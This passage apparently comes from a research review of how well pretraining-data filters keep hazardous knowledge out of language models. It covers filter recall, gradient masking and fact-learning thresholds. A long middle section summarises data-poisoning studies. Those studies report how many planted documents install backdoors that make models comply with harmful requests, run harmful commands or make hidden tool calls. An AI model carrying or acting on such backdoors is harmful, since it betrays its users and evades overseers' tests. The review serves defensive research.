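Filtering a whole corpus by influence would also be difficult at present. Quirke and colleagues tested several attribution methods on GPT-2 by comparing their predictions with the results of retraining the model on different parts of the data. The most accurate method, which works backwards through the entire training run, made predictions that had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. TrackStar, the method that scales best to very large datasets, had a correlation of only 0.18.

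### Counting the survivors

Suppose a corpus contains 400 million documents and one in 100,000, or 4,000 in total, is truly hazardous. A filter with 98% recall removes 3,920 of them and leaves 80. In a corpus ten times the size, the same filter leaves 800. The definition of hazardous text matters as much as the filter. If it covers a subject as broad as the one O'Brien and colleagues removed, tens of thousands of hazardous documents could remain.

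Finding those 80 documents by reading what the filter kept is nearly impossible, because they make up only about one in 5 million of the documents. An auditor who read 100,000 documents chosen at random would have a 2% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read about 15 million, which at a minute each would take more than a century of full-time work. A language model could read them much faster, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in every thousand, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms for each hazardous document it read.

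Testing the filter on known hazardous documents is much easier. Suppose a developer tests it on 300 and it catches them all. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. Up to 40 hazardous documents could still pass the filter in the smaller corpus, and up to 400 in the larger one. To show a miss rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the developer would need a test of about 3,000 documents with no misses.

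This reasoning works only if the known documents are a random sample of the hazardous text in the corpus, and nobody has a complete list from which to draw one. Developers tend to find their examples in scientific journals or with keyword searches and classifiers, so they get documents that a filter would also find easily. The web pages in the test by O'Brien and colleagues are an extreme case, because the blocklist itself had selected them. A fairer sample would come from specialists who searched the corpus in several languages, including its forum posts and lecture notes, without knowing which words the filter looks for.

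## How much surviving text is enough to teach a subject

OpenAI's GPT-2, an early example of learning from very little text, picked up some French from a corpus filtered to English. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, reports that the corpus was built from about 8 million web pages, 40 gigabytes of text in all, and that pages not in English were removed. When the model showed some ability to translate, the researchers ran a language detector over the corpus and found only 10 megabytes of French. That is one part in 4,000, or about as much text as 20 novels. Earlier projects that trained translation systems without paired translations had commonly used about 500 times as much French.

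The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically compiled dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, which beat several systems built for the purpose, though the best of them scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues credit the higher score to the model's strong English. The small amount of surviving French text was enough for GPT-2 to understand some French but hardly enough for it to write French. A model with a good grasp of general biology might likewise need little specialist text to follow a discussion of virology, but much more to produce a correct one.

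The model also learned more from the surviving French text than its size suggests, because some of it came with a translation. One page quoted a politician's post in French and then in English. The model would probably have learned less about translating from ten megabytes of untranslated novels, so the amount of text is only a crude measure of how much a model can learn from it.

Scraps like these are common. In the corpus that Rathi and Radford filtered to remove medicine, their classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents, while a document-level classifier labelled only 18% as medical. Well over half of the documents therefore contained some medical text but would have passed a document filter, though the amount in each was often small.

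### A controlled dose of Spanish

Shilov and colleagues directly varied how much text from the forget domain, Spanish, survived filtering. They had Claude 3 Haiku translate an entire 466-million-token collection of English children's stories into Spanish, which added 718 million tokens. They then hid different percentages of the Spanish from the filter and trained 64-million-parameter models on the text that got through. Hiding 1% left about 7 million Spanish tokens in the training data.

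The filtered model's loss on Spanish fell quickly when even a few stories got through the filter, partly because the same common words and grammar recur in every story. Loss is also easier to reduce when it is high. Shilov and colleagues note that lowering it from 10 to 9 takes far less data than lowering it from 3 to 2. The steep early fall therefore shows that the model had learned some Spanish, but not that it had learned enough to write a story.

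They then measured how much a model learns from missed text under their own method, selective gradient masking, compared with ordinary training. First they trained ordinary models on all the English and increasing amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve of Spanish loss against the number of Spanish tokens. Next they trained a model with their method while hiding some of the Spanish from the classifier. They used the curve to find how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The *leakage* is that number divided by the number of hidden tokens.

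When 20% of the Spanish was left unlabelled, their model trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000. The leakage, which is the second number divided by the first, was about 0.007. For filtering it is always 1, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on the text that the filter missed. To match this result, a filter could miss only about 0.13% of the Spanish.

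Leakage is a ratio, so a model with low leakage may still have learned enough to matter. At about three characters per token, 965,000 tokens is roughly 3 megabytes, or a third of the French that reached GPT-2. The measured ratio may also be somewhat too low, because removing part of a network can make it assign unreasonably low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss even if the underlying knowledge survives. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other Spanish tests but not when they measured leakage, because they wanted fewer settings to adjust across model sizes.

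### Masking gradients instead of deleting text

During training, a procedure calculates a gradient for each parameter, which determines the direction and size of the next change to it. Selective gradient masking blocks some of these changes:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the forget domain. In the Spanish test this was one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of 2,048 hidden units, which process each token separately.
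2. The developer sorts the corpus into text that the classifier confidently labels as the forget domain, text that it confidently labels as harmless, and everything else.
3. On text labelled as the forget domain, the model makes its predictions as usual, but the training procedure sets the gradients of all unreserved parameters to zero. Only the reserved parameters change.
4. On text labelled as harmless, the procedure switches the reserved parameters off while the model makes its predictions. The model therefore learns to do without them.
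5. On everything else, including any hazardous text the classifier missed, training proceeds normally.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero for good.

The protection against missed text depends on step 5, where an unlabelled Spanish story should mostly change the reserved parameters once they have specialised. Shilov and colleagues checked this by comparing gradient sizes in a trained model. They found that Spanish text did change the reserved parameters most, but it also changed the unreserved ones almost as much as English text did. They suspect the direction of those changes matters more than their size, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

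For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when the classifier missed up to 40% of the Spanish, but the model learned English more slowly. By the end of training, its English was about as good as that of a model with a 99% filter four fifths of the way through training.

### Biology in Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment needed no artificial mistakes, because articles labelled as medicine or chemistry already contained biology. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with the weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter, which also removed the neighbouring sciences. They expressed each loss as a compute penalty, the percentage by which they could cut an unfiltered model's training compute and still reach that loss. A penalty of 95% is a 20-fold compute slowdown, and 99% is a 100-fold slowdown.

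| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative values mean that the filtered models learned general subjects better than the unfiltered one, because they used the same compute on a narrower corpus. Masking made training on general knowledge 5% less efficient (6% in another part of the paper). The model trained with masking learned less biology than the strictly filtered one but more of the neighbouring sciences. The researchers repeated the experiment with military topics as the forget domain and found the same pattern.

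The lead on biology is less certain than it looks in the table. The penalties come from curves fitted to four unfiltered models of 34 to 254 million parameters, and even the smallest of these used more than 1% of the largest one's compute. When the researchers fine-tuned the masked model on biology, it needed 350 steps to recover, the same as the strictly filtered model. Its loss fell faster at first than that of a weakly filtered model with equal general knowledge, so some of its biology knowledge was probably suppressed rather than absent.

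A developer can also keep a copy of the masked model from before the final step, for users trusted with the removed subject. With the standard settings, that copy was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking cut the copy's penalty to 30%, but the public version then had a penalty of only 88%, lower than either filter's.

Shilov and colleagues warn against concluding from the filters' 95% figure that filtering is good enough, since a frontier model could learn more from the same surviving text. Their largest models were also too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, so loss was the only measure. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) has since used the method in unlearning research, applying it for anywhere from none to all of the training steps to produce models that vary in how separate the domain to be forgotten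 is from everything else.

### How often a model has to see a fact

Loss on a subject is an average over many words, so it may not show whether a model has learned the particular fact an attacker needs. Experiments with invented facts help because researchers control exactly how often the model sees them. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) cautions that a model may not learn a fact at any clear moment, and instead measures how recall changes with the number of encounters.

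Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of partly trained models and inserted passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars. In some runs, they inserted the same passage ten times, once every 100 training steps. Each time, the probability the model gave to the correct words rose sharply and then began to fall. Knowledge built up only because each repetition came before the gain from the previous one had disappeared. Chang and colleagues argue that if the repetitions are too far apart, the model may never learn the fact, however long the training lasts.

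Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, mixed 2,048 invented facts into pretraining from the start, each paraphrased in many documents. In their bilingual tests, each fact appeared up to 1,000 times in each language. In tests with one language, accuracy began near chance and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. On such a curve, cutting mentions from 1,000 to 500 lowers accuracy no more than cutting them from 40 to 20. A filter therefore has to remove the great majority of the mentions of a common fact before recall falls much.

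The same experiments are relevant to hazardous text in other languages, which English-based filters tend to miss. In a model of 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic, seeing a fact in one language improved recall in the other only 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a model of 7 billion parameters. A Russian article that the filter missed may therefore help little with questions in English, though it would still help with questions in Russian. Gaber and colleagues attribute much of this weak transfer to the two languages having separate tokens. German shares an alphabet and many scientific terms with English, so German text may help more with English questions.

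Limited storage capacity is unlikely to stop a model from learning the text that survives filtering. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models could store about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Even at the lower rate, a model with a billion parameters could store many millions of short facts.

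Larger models also need fewer exposures. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models to memorise random strings of 100 binary digits. Larger models memorised each string after fewer presentations, and every model got faster with practice. Because the strings have no pattern, the models could not have got faster by understanding the material better. When the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones partway through training, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new ones after a single presentation.

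Taken literally, that would mean a single missed page could be enough, but these models only memorised, and many of their strings recurred often. Chang and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure to a fact than one with 1 billion. However, a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than it had after 170 billion. Model size therefore seems a better-supported reason for concern than length of training.

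### When the subject is a tiny share of the corpus

A model may learn almost nothing about a subject from thousands of exposures if the subject is too small a part of the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies with ordinary web text and trained a 70-million-parameter model on the mixture. When biographies made up a quarter of the mixture or less, the model recalled almost none of them. Recall rose steadily only when their share passed 30%. The researchers extended one run with a 20% share until the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and recall stayed near zero.

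Their explanation is that the model must divide a limited capacity between the biographies and the web text. Training favours whatever reduces the total loss most, and a rare fact contributes little to that loss. A larger model has already captured the web-text patterns that reduce the loss more, so it can reduce the loss further by storing rarer facts. This implies a threshold frequency below which a model of a given size does not learn a fact. In a further test at several model sizes, the threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

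These percentages are far above any plausible share for hazardous text that survives filtering, but the threshold applies to how often each fact appears, not to the subject as a whole. Gu and colleagues showed this by removing some of the biographies while keeping their total share constant. With 1.28 million biographies at a share of 20 to 30%, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the facts. With a quarter of the biographies, each appearing four times as often, it recalled 24% of the facts in the full set, nearly everything in the quarter that remained. Stating facts concisely also helped. Adding short summaries of some Wikipedia biographies, equal to 30% of their length, increased the number of facts learned twentyfold.

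This is another reason uneven misses are worse than even ones. If a filter misses 2% of the documents on every topic, each fact becomes 50 times rarer, and many facts could drop below the threshold for learning. If the filter misses a topic entirely, the facts in that topic stay as frequent as before. A surviving table or list of questions and answers may also matter more than a long article, because it repeats the facts with little else around them.

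In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on frequency in larger models. They inserted passages, biographies and test questions between 1 and 256 times into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Models trained on 100 billion tokens memorised a text better than models trained on 500 billion tokens that included it equally often. The models could also forget text that was inserted only early in training. A developer who can't remove all hazardous text should therefore filter most strictly in the final phase, when many developers add extra scientific papers.

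The most direct dose-response experiment used images. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, then tried to elicit unsafe output from each.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

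Raising the share of unsafe images from zero to 1.2% added four percentage points to the rate of unsafe output, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. As with Spanish, the first small amount had the greatest effect for its size. The share of unsafe images also mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 26.2% unsafe output in a collection of 1 million and 20.6% in one of 8 million. Friedrich and colleagues found that all versions behaved almost identically on innocent prompts, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the effect. The model trained on no unsafe images still produced some unsafe output, so some of the behaviour had another source. However, drawing something unsafe is a different ability from knowing a hazardous fact, and an image generator may do this by combining harmless elements.

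These results on share all compare corpora for a model of fixed size. Developers usually enlarge the model and the corpus together, and then the number of documents needed changes little. If both grow tenfold, the threshold share that Gu and colleagues measured falls 14-fold, so a fact that had to appear 1,000 times in the smaller corpus would have to appear about 700 times in the larger one. This estimate extrapolates from invented biographies, but it resembles the near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed to poison models of different sizes.

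Studies of real models also find that size can make up for rarity. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. Recall quality followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the model's size and on how common the topic was in the training data. Those two variables explained 60% of the variation among 16 models from four families. Such correlations could have other causes, but the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites an experiment in which removing documents relevant to a question before training made models worse at answering it.

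### A fact, a subject and a procedure

Whether a model learns a particular fact depends on how many surviving documents state it. Suppose 70,000 hazardous documents get past a filter and each states ten of the 100,000 specialist facts in a field. The average fact then appears seven times. The experiments with invented facts suggest that this is too few for a small model to recall a fact reliably. But facts that every introduction repeats might appear thousands of times, and others only once. Filtering is therefore best at preventing a model from learning the rarest facts. Those may well be the ones an attacker most needs, since common facts are easy to find without a model.

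Fluency in a subject depends more on the total amount of text. A model can learn the usual vocabulary and style of argument from almost any documents in the field, as GPT-2 did with scraps of French. A few million tokens may be enough to improve loss noticeably, but this can happen well before the model gets the details right. A filtered model might therefore sound like a virologist and be wrong about most things that matter in a laboratory.

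For a procedure with many steps, success rises much more sharply with the amount of surviving text. Suppose a procedure has ten necessary steps, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 60%, the model gets the whole procedure right about 0.6% of the time. At 80% this rises to 11%, and at 90% to 35%. An improvement from 60% to 90% would raise the model's score on a quiz about individual steps by half, but its success at the whole procedure more than fiftyfold. If the filter has removed every mention of one step, and neither the model nor the user can fill it in, success stays at zero however well the model knows the other nine.

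Two of the pretraining experiments offer hints about this case. Chang and colleagues tested whether models could combine facts from different sentences of an invented passage. This ability improved less with each exposure than recall of the sentences did, but it also faded more slowly. Gu and colleagues trained models to calculate the slope of a line between two points, which takes several operations, and found the same kind of threshold as for biographies. Neither experiment involves a long procedure whose steps come from different documents.

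In practice, steps are rarely independent, and a model that can check its work may recover from a mistake. How much the model must supply also depends on the user. Someone who can already carry out eight of the ten steps needs only two from the model, and if it gets each right 90% of the time, it will supply both in 81% of attempts. The same surviving text could therefore be enough for a trained biologist but useless to a novice.

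## What data-poisoning results imply for filters

An attacker who poisons a model's training data often wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. Data-poisoning experiments are useful to filter designers because the researchers know exactly how many unwanted documents reached the model.

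Earlier studies of poisoning in pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens in a corpus of 260 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would work instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best ratio for a given amount of compute. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random points in training, three times with each number, for a total of 72 models.

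The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 were not enough to install the backdoor. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training at each size.

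### More clean text made little difference

Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success rate was similar after the same number of poisoned examples, whatever their share. Packing many poisoned examples into a single training step made each one less effective, and they suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

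They then tested fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In a language-switching test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% over the same range of dataset sizes. The number is "near-constant" only in the sense that it barely depends on the amount of clean data, and other settings mattered a good deal. Cutting the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

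The backdoors also faded with further training on clean data. The language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. In fine-tuning, a backdoor planted at the start had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. Knowledge from hazardous text that a filter misses would probably fade less, because such text keeps appearing throughout training.

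### The recall a filter would need

Suppose a model of any size could learn a dangerous capability from more than 250 hazardous documents. If a corpus contains *N* such documents, a filter with recall *r* leaves (1 − *r*) × *N* of them. To leave no more than 250, the filter needs a recall of at least 1 − 250/*N*. In the invented corpus of 400 million documents, 4,000 of them hazardous, the required recall is 93.75%. In a corpus ten times the size, with 40,000 hazardous documents, it is 99.375%.

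| Hazardous documents in the corpus | Left by a filter with 98% recall | Recall needed to leave at most 250 | Recall needed to leave at most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 80 | 93.75% | 97.5% |
| 40,000 | 800 | 99.375% | 99.75% |
| 400,000 | 8,000 | 99.9375% | 99.975% |

The last column allows for a threshold below 250, since Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250. With a limit of 250, a filter with 98% recall is good enough for the first corpus but not the second. It stops being good enough at 12,500 hazardous documents, when the corpus is about three times its original size.

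This calculation assumes that the number of hazardous documents matters more than their share of the training data. If a model learned a subject only when hazardous text made up a certain share of its training data, the same filter would protect both corpora equally well, because the documents it misses make up the same share of each. Shilov and colleagues' argument that larger models need more accurate classifiers holds only if the number of documents a model needs to learn the subject grows more slowly than the number the filter misses.

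The calculation also assumes that hazardous text grows in proportion to the corpus, which may be wrong for specialist subjects. A developer that already has most of the published papers on a subject can't find ten times as many by crawling more of the web. It might find more copies, summaries and discussions of them, but it can remove exact copies without knowing whether they are hazardous.

### Harder behaviours need more documents

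Research on poisoning during fine-tuning had already suggested that model size offers little protection. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an attack in which 100 planted examples made models misclassify text. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as one with 770 million. However, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that when the same researchers tried to make models produce useless output, their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least susceptible.

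*SilentCall* (2026) supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, with 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor made an AI agent, a model that can use software tools, secretly make an extra tool call. But the attack needed many more poisoned examples than in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, and success became common only at about 1,000.

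Souly and colleagues left open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned documents in pretraining. The best evidence that they do comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command when it encountered a trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, no agent of any size ran the harmful command, even with 32 attempts at each task.

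With 50,000 documents, the agents ran the command at least once on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of tasks, from the smallest model to the largest. These were single runs, so the lack of a steady trend with model size may be due to chance. Hu and colleagues found that the attack worked much more reliably when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents. With the more effective of their two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 92.7% of tasks.

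Complexity may not explain the whole difference. Hu and colleagues tested their agents after full post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish during pretraining. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their language-switching model to answer in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. Even a simple backdoor might therefore need far more than 250 documents to survive full post-training. Hazardous knowledge may survive post-training more easily, since refusal training mostly leaves a model's knowledge intact.

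Hu and colleagues conclude that filters meant to catch poison need near-perfect recall. Their own results with 250 documents only weakly support this, because all of those attacks failed. They also rely on the earlier finding about simpler backdoors and on the fact that larger models were easier to poison when the same share of the training data was poisoned.

### Facts and opinions without a trigger

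Hazardous documents have no trigger, so the closest comparisons are experiments in which researchers plant facts or opinions and then ask the model about them in ordinary questions. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that it typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 invented documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, to make a model treat one false claim as true. Less plausible claims took more. A fact that a filter has removed is true and probably fits the other science the model has learned, so the model might need fewer documents to learn it. But those thousands of documents taught only one claim, and a dangerous skill may require hundreds of facts.

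A model that has learned to repeat a statement may also fail to use it in other tasks. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on statements that named the wrong capital for a country, with 1,000 statements per country. When asked directly, the models preferred the wrong capital 96–100% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu then had a simple program pick the capital from eight cities using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities. The program picked the wrong capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

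The game somewhat understates the effect because the program can still find the right city after one wrong answer. The models had also learned the true capitals in pretraining, and this knowledge may have competed with the planted answer. A model that had never read about a hazardous subject might have no such knowledge. Even so, a test of factual recall alone could greatly overstate how much a leak helps with a task.

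Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of people arrested for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. They often repeated the story without the exact number. If the same happens with leaked scientific papers, a model could describe a procedure in outline but get the quantities wrong.

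The share of planted text in the training data may matter more for opinions than for backdoors. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short texts that favoured one of two rival companies. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, increasing the corpus in proportion to model size while keeping the planted share constant. The largest model therefore saw about 20 times as much planted text as the smallest. If only the number of examples mattered, the largest model should have been more biased, but before fine-tuning the bias was roughly the same at every size. Another explanation is that the bias had already levelled off, so more examples added little.

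After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of its bias, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for harmful commands, which larger models were more likely to run after post-training. Evidently there is no general rule for how size affects what survives post-training.

Researchers also relate general damage from poisoning to the poisoned share of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the rise in a model's perplexity on clean text is roughly proportional to that share raised to a power, which depends on the model's size and how long it has trained. This is consistent with the result on backdoors, because a model can learn to respond to one trigger without any noticeable change in its predictions of ordinary text.

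The evidence on facts is mixed. Wei and colleagues found in their memorisation tests the dilution that Souly and colleagues did not see with backdoors. But Wei's model with 8 billion parameters memorised texts from fewer copies than the one with 1 billion. Adding a single copy of a test question to the smaller corpus raised accuracy on some tests, but learning the answers brought little or no improvement on new questions of the same kind. On one test of common sense, the models did worse on questions they had seen in a different format than on questions they had never seen. A very small leak may therefore let a model recite an answer without being able to use it.

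### How a leak differs from an attack

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why so little poison can be enough. It analyses a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two classes of data. An attacker adds a trigger to a fraction π of the examples in one class and gives them the wrong label. If the neuron can only combine the features it starts with, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as π<sup>−1/2</sup>. If it can also learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the strength needed grows as π<sup>−1/4</sup>. Making the poison 10,000 times rarer therefore requires a trigger 100 times as strong in the first case, but only 10 times as strong in the second.

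In this theory, an attacker can make up for having few examples by choosing a more distinctive trigger. The trigger still has to get stronger as the poison gets rarer, so the theory explains why dilution does little to stop an attack, but not why the number of poisoned examples needed should stay exactly constant. A leaked virology paper has no comparable advantage, because its terms also appear in many harmless papers, which teach the model to continue them in other ways.

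Poisoned documents are also much more repetitive than scientific papers. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, all 250 documents taught the same association. In the earlier example of a field with 100,000 specialist facts, a model that learned everything in 250 leaked papers with ten facts each would learn at most 2.5% of the field's facts.

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues provide a rough check on whether any 250 documents are enough to teach a model the whole subject. The filter probably missed tens of thousands of threat-related documents, yet the models scored near chance on questions without answer options. If any 250 documents were enough, they should have done much better. But the models were small by current standards, and the quiz covers so many topics that it could easily miss a model that had learned one dangerous procedure well.

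The strongest reason to take the poisoning results seriously is that a filter's misses may cluster on one topic. If 250 of the 800 documents missed in the larger invented corpus describe the same procedure, they resemble poison much more closely than misses spread across many topics would. A developer would then need to know the filter's recall on each dangerous topic.

Some poisoning results also suggest that a leak could have more effect than its size implies. When Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, the attack's success rate with the more effective trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Documents that described the target behaviour in ordinary prose worked far better than examples of it. Scientific papers describe things in prose too, so a model might act on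 what it has read without seeing a demonstration. However, the target behaviour was to reproduce one fixed command, which takes much less understanding than adapting a laboratory procedure.

The argument for ever-higher recall rests mainly on the untested premise that the number of documents needed to teach knowledge or a skill stays constant as models and corpora grow together. Wei and colleagues measured opposing effects of model size and corpus size. If the two effects cancel out, the recall figures in the table are about right, but if model size has the greater effect, filters will need to improve even faster. The threshold that Gu and colleagues measured for invented biographies suggests that model size has a slightly greater effect when model and corpus grow at the same rate.

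Developers don't always scale model size and training data together, though. Many train a model of modest size on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, because a small model is cheaper to run. The results on facts suggest that each missed document would then have less effect on the model, so a filter with constant recall might protect it about as well as before. The backdoor results don't support this, because 250 poisoned documents still worked when Souly and colleagues trained their smaller models on up to four times as much clean text.

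## Whether a model can infer removed facts from the text that remains

Even if a filter missed nothing, a model might reconstruct a removed fact from the remaining text, during training or later by reasoning in writing when a user asks. Models are much better at this when they reason in writing, but the strongest ones now need to do so less than they used to.

### Hidden facts with thousands of clues

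*Connecting the Dots* reports five experiments, including the one in which a model identified an unnamed city as Paris. In each, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on documents that gave a little evidence about a hidden fact. They then asked the model about the fact and required it to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Task | What each training document contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
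|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction between an unnamed city and a known one | Which city it was | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | The result of one coin flip | Which coins were biased, and how strongly | Beat guessing on which side a coin favoured, but couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones |
| Functions | One input and one output of a named rule | The rule | Wrote correct definitions for most of the simple rules |
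| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed rules | Both rules | Slightly better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden zeros and ones was odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the correct value a probability of 80% on average |

In the locations task, the researchers invented labels such as "City 50337" for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and wrote about 5,000 documents for each. They used only distances to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added random errors of up to 200 kilometres, so that the models couldn't rely on a nearby city or a memorised distance. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a local dish from five options, four of them from nearby countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

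The model probably made the inference during fine-tuning, before anyone asked it a question. When the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, again without written reasoning, it did worse than the fine-tuned model on every task and essentially failed on three.

Familiarity strongly influenced what the models inferred. When the unnamed city was Ankara, they took it for Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used only famous cities in the main experiment. Results also varied between very similar rules. The models could write down a rule that subtracts 1 about 65% of the time, but for a rule that adds 5 they tended to suggest adding 1, 2 or 3. In a separate run they could also write down a rule that adds 883, so they weren't only recalling common examples.

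The coin task shows that a model can absorb evidence without being able to report it correctly. When asked whether a biased coin landed on one side 70% or 80% of the time, every model preferred 80%, even when the true answer was 70%. But the preference was stronger in models trained on the 80% coin, and the researchers correctly sorted 22 of 24 models by comparing its strength. Even an ideal statistician would need at least 122 flips to tell the two coins apart with 90% reliability.

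GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues tried with both models. On three of them, GPT-4 had learned the training task no better than GPT-3.5, so the improvement seems to come from better inference. The researchers caution that OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently.

All five tasks are easier than reconstructing a removed subject. Each hidden fact had more than a thousand similarly formatted documents devoted to it, whereas hints in a real corpus are scattered among unrelated text. The models also already knew about Paris, so they only had to connect a new label to it to use what they had read about French food. A model that has never read about a subject may have no existing knowledge to connect the clues to. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences where safety is at stake, but added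 that the variety of pretraining data might help a model as well as hinder it.

Some inferences from harmless text are also hard to predict. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment from 2025 in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. The model then behaved in general as if it were living in that century.

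In a related kind of inference, the user supplies observations and the model has to explain them using its training data. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in one of these styles, as if it had written the replies itself, and asked for its name. The model could identify itself as Pangolin but mostly failed to identify itself as the other two. It was less likely to give the name Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's replies than before.

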